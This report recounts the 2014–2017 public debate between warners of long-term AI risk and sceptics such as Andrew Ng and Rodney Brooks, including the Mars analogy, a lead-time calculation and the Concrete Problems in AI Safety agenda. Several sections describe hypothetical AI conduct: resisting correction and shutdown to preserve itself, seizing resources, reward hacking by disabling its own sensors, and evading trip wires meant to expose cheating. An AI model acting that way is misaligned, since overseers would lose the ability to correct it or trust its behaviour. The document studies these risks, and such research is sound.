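# How AI researchers and technology-policy groups pushed back against warnings of long-term AI risk, 2014–2017

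## What warnings were the sceptics answering?

Between 2014 and 2017, an argument about the far future of artificial intelligence spread from a few specialist circles to newspapers, conference stages and government reports. Some people warned of long-term AI risk, the possibility that future AI at least as capable as people causes catastrophe or human extinction. The best known were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates. None of the four did technical AI research for a living, though many of the people who answered them did. Prominent AI researchers, some writers and at least one Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), replied that the fear was premature, confused or harmful. This report uses "sceptics" for those who publicly doubted in those years that long-term AI risk deserved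 attention then.

The dispute involved three levels of machine ability. Narrow AI, the only kind in use in 2014, does one kind of task, such as labelling images. Bostrom wrote of a chess program in *Superintelligence* (2014), "It plays chess; it can do no other." Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Bostrom had in mind a machine with common sense that could learn, reason and plan across many fields, but surveys of researchers have used other definitions, and the arrival dates they report depend on the wording. Bostrom's book gives a working definition of superintelligence, which Fitch quotes when interviewing him in *Letter from Utopia*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

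### The warnings, 2014–2015

Bostrom's book came first. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), described it as a dense work that brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life, yet became a best-seller. Its most quoted image compares humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". The book was more careful about dates. Bostrom pointed out that forecasters had been placing human-level AI about twenty years ahead since the 1940s, and that the expected date had receded by a year every year. From the expert surveys of the time, he concluded only that there was a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level AI by mid-century. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the passage in full.

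Musk recommended the book on Twitter in 2014 and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." He made his more famous remark at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aerospace symposium on 24 October 2014, according to Silicon Republic. An audience member had asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out.

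In an interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech software, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. He praised it, then said, as quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He argued that such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held humans back. For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought people would stay in charge "for a decently long time" but allowed that a machine cleverer than its makers might conceivably destroy them.

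Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, in a Reddit question-and-answer session that Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported the same day. Asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines first to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if managed well. He expected them to become a concern "a few decades after that". Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* quoted the end of his answer, where he agreed with Musk and said he did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

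None of these remarks set a near date for the danger, and Gates said it was decades away. The objection that the fear was premature is stronger against someone who expects disaster soon than against someone who wants work to begin early.

### The argument behind them

Musk, Hawking and Gates each gave their warnings in a sentence or two. The reasoning is in Bostrom's book and an earlier paper. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the argument's two central claims. The argument runs as follows.

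1. People can probably build human-level AI at some point, and human ability is not a natural stopping place. Bostrom compares progress to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station.
2. Designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that outdoes people at all such work could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion".
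3. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he argues that more or less any level of that skill could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Many different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost anything. They include staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking and gaining resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
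5. A superintelligence with a misaligned goal, one that differs from what its makers wanted, would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take resources on which people depend. It would also be better than people at getting its way. Since nobody knows how to specify the right goal, research on the problem should start well before such a machine exists.

The difficulty of specifying a goal is easy to underrate. A machine could cause harm by doing what its makers asked. Brundage repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, in which a machine told to keep humans "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

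The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, as Bostrom notes, and on its own it gives no reason to think that a dangerous goal is likely. The case that one is likely has to rest on the difficulty of specifying a safe goal. The convergence thesis is also qualified, since it concerns "many" agents in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals. The speed of self-improvement was the least settled point, even among sympathetic readers. Brundage, who thought the book had demolished the case for ignoring the subject, still wrote that it "hardly settles the issue". Slower self-improvement would leave more time to notice and repair a bad goal, though it would not make the goal a good one.

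None of the five steps depends on malice. Bostrom's example machines have goals such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi for ever, or making as many paperclips as possible. Harm comes about because people, or things that people need, are in the way or are useful as material. Bostrom opens the 2012 paper by warning against attributing human passions to machines. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who described pulp-magazine covers showing a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether a giant insect would. Bostrom also avoids the word "drive" for a machine's tendency to preserve itself. He observes that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly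 everything else they want. Similarly, a machine that placed no value on its own survival could still have reason to keep running until it finished its task.

The argument also does not depend on AI being conscious. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, made this explicit in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge dated 14 November 2014. The primary concern, he wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*). The trouble starts when a system makes such decisions in pursuit of values that do not quite match humanity's. Vinding disagrees in *Consciousness*, arguing that an entity without consciousness could not outdo the best humans in practically every field, since wisdom and scientific creativity draw on conscious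 experience. If he is right, a system would need consciousness to have that ability, but the danger would still come from combining the ability with the wrong goal.

### The Terminator in the picture

Some news reports instead linked the warnings to the "Terminator" films, in which a military computer turns on humanity and sends out armed robots. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to the films. The technology site eTeknix ran Musk's demon remark under a picture labelled "terminator 2", and The Daily Dot ended its article with a joke about contacting Skynet, the computer in the films. Musk had mentioned "Terminator" himself, but his point was closer to Bostrom's. Quartz quoted him as saying that the makers of the machines in the film had not expected that outcome.

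Khatchadourian observed that both sides appeared in caricature because the argument took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals. The demon and the killer robot are malicious, but Bostrom's argument does not involve malice. Sceptics who replied that machines have no wish to rule were therefore answering the caricature, and perhaps Musk's metaphor, but not Bostrom's example of the paperclip machine.

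### The open letter of January 2015

The warnings also led to an open letter that many researchers signed. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, which Musk attended. By 11 January the institute had published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as Galef announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

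The letter is mild. Its signatories call AI's potential benefits huge, describe the end of disease and poverty as conceivable, and recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They come closest to a demand in the clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached paper lists research topics, from law and economics to computer security. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and the signatories ask for no ban, pause or regulation. Four days later, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for such research, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

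The letter had more than 70 signatories at the start, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total was close to 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter, and the Future of Life Institute's page later showed 11,251. Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Yudkowsky signed, as did Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

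The early signatories also include people who argued publicly, then or later, that fears of superintelligence were overdone: Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory; Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI; Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney; Grady Booch of IBM; and the law professor Ryan Calo. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, also signed, and within the month The Week's *Bill Gates* reported that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks, two of the best-known sceptics, are not among the names that *AI Magazine* printed.

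A signature is therefore poor evidence of what someone thought about extinction. A researcher could agree with the letter's wording because they wanted AI to be reliable, and still find Bostrom's scenario far-fetched. Press coverage tended to merge concern about reliability with fear of extinction. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* presented the letter as an attempt to combat the technology's dangers and mentioned Hawking's prediction of the end of humanity nearby.

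### What AI could do at the time

The letter's signatories credited AI with "remarkable successes in various component tasks", among them speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. Each success belonged to a narrow system. Bostrom had drafted fragments of his book with speech-recognition software, and he noted that face recognition was already in use at border crossings in Europe and Australia. He also wrote that translation remained imperfect and that common sense and language understanding had proved very hard. According to Khatchadourian, AI systems in late 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door.

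The board game Go shows how hard it was to judge the pace of AI progress. By 2012 the best programs played at the level of a very strong amateur, and Bostrom estimated that at that rate of improvement they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. People worried about AI could point out that even Bostrom had expected this to take longer, while sceptics could answer that AlphaGo played only Go.

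Many of the early rebuttals argued from the limits of present AI systems. Brundage complained in 2015 that opinion pieces kept citing these limits, which Bostrom had never denied. He said they missed a key point of Bostrom's book, that highly intelligent AI might be decades or more away but keeping it safe was a large enough challenge to justify serious research already.

### The main sceptical statements, by date

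- 2014: Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, argues that disaster requires a long chain of "ifs" and is "improbable", as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes him.
- November 2014: Rodney Brooks, a robot builder and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, publishes an essay that puts malevolent AI centuries away.
- January 2015: the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that stories of AI tyranny project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.
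- January 2015: Yoshua Bengio tells Popular Science that AI research could one day face "a kind of wall".
- March 2015: Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compares the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.
- November 2015: the New Yorker quotes Oren Etzioni on a "Frankenstein complex" and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on what he considers a religious belief.
- January 2016: ITIF gives its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI.
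- September 2016: Etzioni publishes a poll of leading AI researchers and concludes that experts do not see superintelligence as a threat.
- March 2017: Michael Shermer, publisher of Skeptic magazine, writes in Scientific American that there is "plenty of time" to build in safeguards.
- September 2017: Brooks returns to the subject with an essay on seven common errors in predicting AI.

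## Is worrying about advanced AI like worrying about overpopulation on Mars?

Andrew Ng gave the sceptics one of their best-known lines. He had taught AI at Stanford and helped to create Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain, before the Chinese search company Baidu hired him in 2014 to run its research. Between February 2015 and March 2017 he compared fear of dangerous AI to worry about overpopulation on another planet at least five times, in changing words. The comparison rests on three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

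- No path leads from current software to dangerous AI.
- Nobody knows when dangerous AI might arrive, and it may be centuries away.
- Nobody can do anything useful about it now.

### The versions, 2015–2017

The earliest version of the comparison comes from Ng's interview with the website Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. It was online by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it under the same title on the robotics site Robohub. Ng said he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil", and that he did not work on preventing that for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution on Mars and it would be a pressing issue, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thus allowed that the problem might one day be deadly,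 but objected to working on it in 2015.

In March 2015 Ng spoke at a conference run by the chip maker Nvidia. According to the abstract printed by insideHPC (2015), hype had linked deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, to everything "from world peace to evil killer robots", and Ng would help separate hype from reality. Another 2015 version of his Mars comparison, probably from the same conference, appears in a later blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023). In that version, Ng began with "a big difference between intelligence and sentience", conceded that a race of killer robots might exist in the far future, and then made the Mars comparison.

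In December, at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at the NIPS research conference, Ng changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported both the joke and Ng's endorsement of long-term safety research, which people quote much less often. He said the research was not his cup of tea, but that someone should be working on it.

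In March 2016, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, Ng repeated his Mars comparison: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) also quoted him as having no objection to committees that studied the question, though he did not want to sit on one. A year later, in a talk at Stanford, he combined his earlier wordings into "evil AI killer robots" and said he saw no clear path to sentient AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Andrew Ng*, 2017).

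Each version of the wording makes the fear easier to dismiss by adding something Bostrom's argument doesn't need. "Evil" adds malice, "sentient" adds consciousness, and "killer robots" adds a body and a weapon. Ng's points about the limits of the software, the timing of advanced AI and the usefulness of early work do bear on Bostrom's argument, but he could have made them without mentioning robots.

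He was more consistent in warning about job losses. In the Fusion interview he expected smart machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he predicted that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, though he added in an interview that the United States might not be ready for one and that paying people to study might work better. By 2017 he was saying that talk of evil AI served to whitewash job losses. This was an early form of the complaint that such warnings distract from present harms.

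### Was there a path from the software of 2015?

Ng's best technical evidence was machine translation. He told Fusion that systems translating between English and Chinese had "read" nearly all the world's text that existed in both languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

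The evidence supports the claim that people and machines learned differently. It gives weaker support to the further claim about human-level AI, because an inefficient learner can sometimes match an efficient one if it has enough data. Ng could partly answer this objection, because the translation systems had already used nearly all the paired text and could not simply be given more.

Ng gave a more general version of the argument in a September 2015 Fortune interview, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015). He said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system sees many examples of an input X with the right output Y, such as an email and the label "spam", and learns to produce Y for a new X. He called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason the hype about superintelligence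 was overblown. People also learn by looking at the world without being given the answers, and the algorithms for that were rudimentary.

In the same interview, though, Ng said that much of AI's progress came from more computing power and more data, which he admitted was an unpopular opinion among academics. He compared computers to a rocket's engine and data to its fuel. This view is in tension with the need for different ideas, because if it was right, engineers could make AI systems considerably more capable by building larger versions of what they had.

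Both halves of Ng's view were partly right. The language models of the 2020s did need new ideas, including a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Their developers also got round the shortage of paired translations by training them mainly to predict the next word of ordinary text, which is far more plentiful. That task still maps X to Y, with the text so far as the input and the next word as the output, but the answers come from the text itself. The resulting models translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects, though they are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads. Ng was right that the software of 2015 would not develop into such systems on its own, but wrong to treat a narrow training task as a good sign that a system could learn only narrow skills from it.

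Neither point settles whether such systems are dangerous. The claim that no path existed was also weaker than it sounded, because researchers can see only the paths people have already found. When Fusion's interviewer asked Ng to project forty years of progress and say whether he foresaw sentient AI, Ng replied with the point about different algorithms, and the interviewer said Ng had not answered the question.

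### What follows from an unknown date?

Ng told Fusion that AI might turn evil "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now—I don't know". He gave the same range for general intelligence in an interview for Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*. At the NIPS symposium, according to Krakovna's summary, he argued instead that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so any longer forecast is useless.

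These two positions are inconsistent, because if nobody can forecast beyond five years, "hundreds of years" is as useless a forecast as "twenty years". Murray Shanahan, one of the symposium's organisers, made a similar point on the day, saying that complete uncertainty past five years means one cannot rule out general AI in twenty. Yann LeCun of Facebook described the uncertainty better to the same audience, comparing progress towards general AI to travelling through mountains in fog, where some peaks are visible and an unknown number are hidden.

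Readers of the Fusion interview had raised a similar objection on the forum LessWrong. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter distinguished confidence that powerful AI will come soon from the view that, given broad uncertainty, people should not be confident of having all the time they need. Critics tended to merge the two. The commenter attributed the second view, which is much easier to defend, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied long-term AI risk.

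In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom expressly declines in his book to argue that a breakthrough is near. They were answering Oren Etzioni, who had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. They recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good warning against trusting an eminent scientist's "never", but it is weak evidence about AI, since anyone could collect as many stories of breakthroughs that experts expected and that did not come.

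Stuart Russell had replied to Ng in print by October 2019. His magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, called the Mars comparison a false analogy. He argued that it persuades partly because listeners sense that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars in the first place, whereas people were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

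Ng's own job illustrates Russell's point. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on Ng's new laboratory and a development office in Silicon Valley. But Russell's analogy assumes that the ship under construction was bound for Mars, which Ng denied. It also makes the preparation look easier than it was, because engineers know what people breathe, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how a human-level AI would work or what would make one safe.

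Russell's other argument was that when to start work on a problem depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. This does not depend on which version of the Mars analogy is right. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know how long the work would take. The arrival date of AI is unknown, unlike the asteroid's, so the argument has to rely on probabilities.

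### A worked example of lead time

Let F(t) be the chance that human-level AI arrives within t years, and suppose, for illustration, that F(20) = 10% and F(50) = 50%. A research programme that starts after a delay of d years and takes L years finishes in year d + L, so the chance that human-level AI arrives before the programme finishes is F(d + L).

Two of the answers follow at once. A 20-year programme that starts today has a 10% chance of finishing too late, and a 50-year programme has a 50% chance. For a 30-year programme the two assumed figures fix only a range, from 10% to 50%. If the chance rises in a straight line between year 20 and year 50, it reaches about 23% by year 30 and 37% by year 40. (If instead the yearly risk stays constant for as long as AI has not arrived, the figures are 26% and 39%, so the choice makes little difference.)

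| Length of programme | Start now | Start in 10 years | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 23% | 37% |
| 30 years | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| 50 years | 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |

*Illustrative chance that human-level AI arrives before the safety programme is finished.*

On these numbers, human-level AI will probably not arrive for decades, but delaying a 20-year programme by 20 years still raises the chance of finishing too late from 10% to 37%. A person can therefore agree with Ng that human-level AI is unlikely in the next two decades and still conclude that the work should start now.

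The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance that human-level AI arrives within 50 years is only 1%, which is closer to what Ng seemed to believe, then any programme that finishes within that time has at most a 1% chance of being late, and delay adds less than one percentage point to that chance. Some people would still pay to remove a 1% chance of an extinction-level accident, but the money and talent would have strong competing uses. Finishing late might also not lead to catastrophe, since the first human-level systems might be safe anyway.

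The example also assumes that a year of research now is worth as much as a year of research later, and I think Ng's case is stronger here than on dates. If the first 20 years of work achieve nothing because nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like, the 30-year programme finishes in year 50 whether it starts now or everyone waits. If early work is half as productive as later work, a programme that starts now finishes in year 40, and the chance of being late is 37%, compared with 50% from waiting. The lead-time argument therefore holds only if early work is worth something, though it can be worth much less than later work.

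### Could anyone do useful work in 2015?

"I don't know how to productively work on that," Ng told Fusion. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought this was a fair description of the situation, and another took Ng to mean that he saw no fruitful open problem. His challenge was reasonable, because most of the writing on long-term AI risk up to then was philosophical, and a researcher who trained speech-recognition systems would have found little in it to try out.

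At the NIPS symposium, Ng sat on a panel that had to answer the challenge. According to the programme in CSER's *NIPS 2015*, the organisers asked what research was "worth starting today to maximize the probability of a positive outcome" if the quest for human-level AI succeeded. Krakovna recorded specific suggestions from another panellist, Shane Legg of DeepMind, including keeping a system's goals stable, making systems that people can interrupt, and containing a system while testing it. Legg called AI safety both overblown and underemphasised, because the media wrongly portrayed the danger as imminent while hard research problems got too little attention.

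Six months later, in June 2016, a group of machine-learning researchers published a list worked out in much more detail. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They described five research problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

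- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot shuts off its own vision. The literal objective is met and the purpose is lost.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people have no time to check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
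- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its habits in one place and now works in another, where harsh factory cleaning materials would do damage, and it should notice that its training no longer fits.

The discussion of side effects shows the sort of work Amodei and colleagues had in mind. A designer cannot list every object that a robot might break, so it seems natural to penalise change in general. The simplest method subtracts from the robot's reward a penalty that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start, but this would also make the robot resist changes that other people make and changes that would happen anyway. A better version compares the future if the robot carries out its plan with the future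 if it does nothing. However, doing nothing can itself be harmful, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. One could then replace "doing nothing" with a policy already known to be safe, and look for improvements from there.

They proposed an experiment for this too. A program would move a block through a simulated room full of vases, which would be in new places each time. Researchers would test whether the program learned to avoid them without being told to. For oversight, they suggested training a program to play Atari games while giving it its true score only rarely. For distributional shift, they suggested a speech recogniser that could detect when an unfamiliar accent was making its transcriptions unreliable. This last proposal was close to Ng's own work, since his laboratory worked on speech recognition.

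According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, Amodei was a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in the spring of 2015. Ng headed the research organisation that included the laboratory. Amodei was later one of two lead authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which draws on Ng's earlier research. The paper suggests that a system which might tamper with its own reward could use one fixed in advance, and that designers might obtain it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. It cites a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell for this method, which Ng had helped to develop fifteen years before he said he did not know how to work on the problem.

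Amodei and colleagues sided with the sceptics on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents. They thought discussing these was unnecessary and could become speculative and imprecise, and they preferred to study practical problems in current machine learning. They also agreed that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, have limited power to do harm. Most of the products Ng described to Fortune were of this kind. But Amodei and colleagues were concerned about the field's move towards agents that learn by trial and error, work in more complicated surroundings and act without a person checking each step. They expected the practical problems they studied to become more important as systems became more capable.

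"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows that by 2016 researchers could state safety problems precisely enough to run experiments on them. It does not show, or claim, that solving them would make a superintelligence safe. The paper described many of its ideas as preliminary and a full solution to reward hacking as very difficult. It suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires to reveal a system's attempt to cheat, but noted that a sufficiently capable system might recognize and avoid them.

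*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three problems from the 2016 list to a real case each, and looks for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks don't deal with adequately. This is some evidence that the 2016 list described real failures, but incompletely. It is enough to answer the claim that nothing useful could be done, because it shows that researchers could find real problems years before the systems that worried Bostrom existed, even if much of what they tried first would need replacing.

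Ng had conceded much of this by December 2015, when he said that someone should do the research. The remaining disagreement was about how many people should do it and how much public attention it deserved. The Mars comparison was a poor description of that disagreement, because nobody thinks anyone should be working on overpopulation there.

### Ng's position since 2023

Ng's comparison came up again in the spring of 2023, when researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* noted that he had not signed and raised the possibility that he was embarrassed about his prediction. His later remarks suggest that he simply disagreed with the letter.

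In September 2026, after AI researchers and executives issued new warnings, Ng told Bloomberg TV that fears of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reported that he was "quite dismayed" by the warnings and called them a wave of public relations. Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the executives calling for a slower pace.

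Ng still rejected the extinction scenario, but in the remarks that Asianet Newsable reported, he no longer said that the danger was centuries away or that nobody could work on it productively. He accepted that AI posed real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wanted the industry to treat them as "practical engineering problems" and improve its testing and safeguards. Amodei and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2016.

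## Why did Rodney Brooks think malevolent AI was centuries away?

Rodney Brooks, like Ng, thought that worry about dangerous AI was premature, but he gave more reasons and later put dates on many of his predictions. He had co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. He later helped ITIF with a 2016 report and sat on a Stanford panel about the future of AI. He argued from what robots could not do in 2014, which is a good reason to think that much remained to be invented but a much weaker reason to think that inventing it would take centuries.

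### What would a malevolent machine need?

Brooks published his first essay on the subject on Rethink Robotics' website in November 2014, a few weeks after Musk's remark about the demon. Robohub reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks told readers to "relax. Chill." and thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Motherboard called the essay "an excellent case" against fear-mongering.

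Brooks first argued that deep learning does not produce understanding. A network that has processed many videos may form a category that matches cats, he wrote, but it does not know what a cat is, or that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders. It cannot explain how it knows that something is a cat, or work out what would follow if it were wrong. It also lacks volition, by which Brooks meant intentions and wants of its own, and he saw nothing in deep learning that would supply it.

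Brooks did not expect faster computers to supply what malevolent AI would need. People had been flying winged machines for over a century, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only very recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Computing power helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Brooks also doubted that a brain is a kind of computer. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce everything the worm does before he would believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within 50 years.

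Brooks also used his own products as examples. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, because most others did repetitive work or had a human operator. The Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and keeps circling over a dirty patch until the rattle of dirt in its suction system dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it does not know that people or houses exist. Baxter stops when it bumps into someone and notices when it has dropped a part, but it does not know that the person in its way and the person who trains it are the same kind of thing.

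Nobody was really trying to give such robots the knowledge held in a system like IBM's Watson, a question-answering program. Researchers had known for decades that they could not link a machine's symbols to the things the symbols stand for, a difficulty called the symbol grounding problem. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had tried to write down common sense, spending twenty years, by Brooks's count, collecting millions of hand-written statements about the world, but no AI system had mastered even a simple understanding of the world as a result.

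Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" that could outdo people's, and enough understanding of humans to outwit them. He considered each much harder than landing on a branch and expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". He thought AI could have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, but only with spectacular luck.

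Brooks described the robots of 2014 accurately, and he knew them better than almost anyone. His list of what a malevolent AI would need is less convincing. A machine can hurt people without having any concept of them, and a Roomba pursues its goal with no concept of who lives in the house. Brooks could fairly answer that people would switch such a machine off, and that a machine they could not stop would have to understand them. But that answer does not cover a machine that understands people well and pursues some other goal, a case the essay does not discuss. His wording also does not require hands, since a system with internet access could use money, messages and other people's labour as its tools.

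### Does ignorance about dates support "centuries"?

For evidence on timing, Brooks relied on a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. He reported that experts' predictions did not differ from other people's, and that the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. "To me that says that no one knows, they just guess," he wrote. In the LessWrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, someone asked one of the two researchers whether this was a fair summary, and the researcher answered "Yeah."

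Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the first finding, which compared experts with non-experts, resulted from a spreadsheet error, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. But Brooks's point depends only on the second finding.

If forecasters always say "about twenty years", a reader should discount the next such forecast, but that doesn't support a forecast of two hundred years. Brooks was as inconsistent here as Ng. He wrote "centuries", called the time scale of AI "a completely open question" in the next paragraph, and cited the study in the paragraph after that.

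Brooks also argued that several different inventions have to arrive before the dangerous machine can, a point the study does not address. To illustrate how much this matters with made-up figures, suppose the machine he described is 300 years away on average.

- If it takes one breakthrough, and that breakthrough is equally likely in every year until it comes, the chance of having it within 30 years is still about 10%.
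- If it takes three breakthroughs in a row, each taking 100 years on average, the chance of having all three within 30 years is about 0.4%.

The average wait is the same in both cases, but the second person has much more reason to relax. Brooks's list of requirements puts him in roughly the second person's position. The calculation fails if one advance can supply several of the abilities at once, or if the machine doesn't need all the abilities he lists.

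### The reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Rob Bensinger replied to Brooks on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2015, addressing both timelines and volition. On timelines, MIRI agreed that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive and objected only to Brooks's confidence that it was far away.

Brooks thought a machine would need volition, or intentions of its own, before it could be a threat. MIRI disagreed and, like Russell, argued that skill at choosing actions combined with a wrong goal is enough. A chess program, for example, has no wants in Brooks's sense but still makes moves that beat its opponent.

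Commenters on LessWrong, where many people shared MIRI's concerns, were more divided. One agreed with most of what Brooks had written and thought safety research "probably mostly premature", but would not rule out an unexpected breakthrough within 25 years. Another also expected AI to be far off but rejected the advice to relax, arguing that starting early would improve the chances of making it safe. A third pointed out that Brooks had argued against machines that are evil on purpose and had not directly addressed machines that do not care about people.

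### Seven errors in predicting AI

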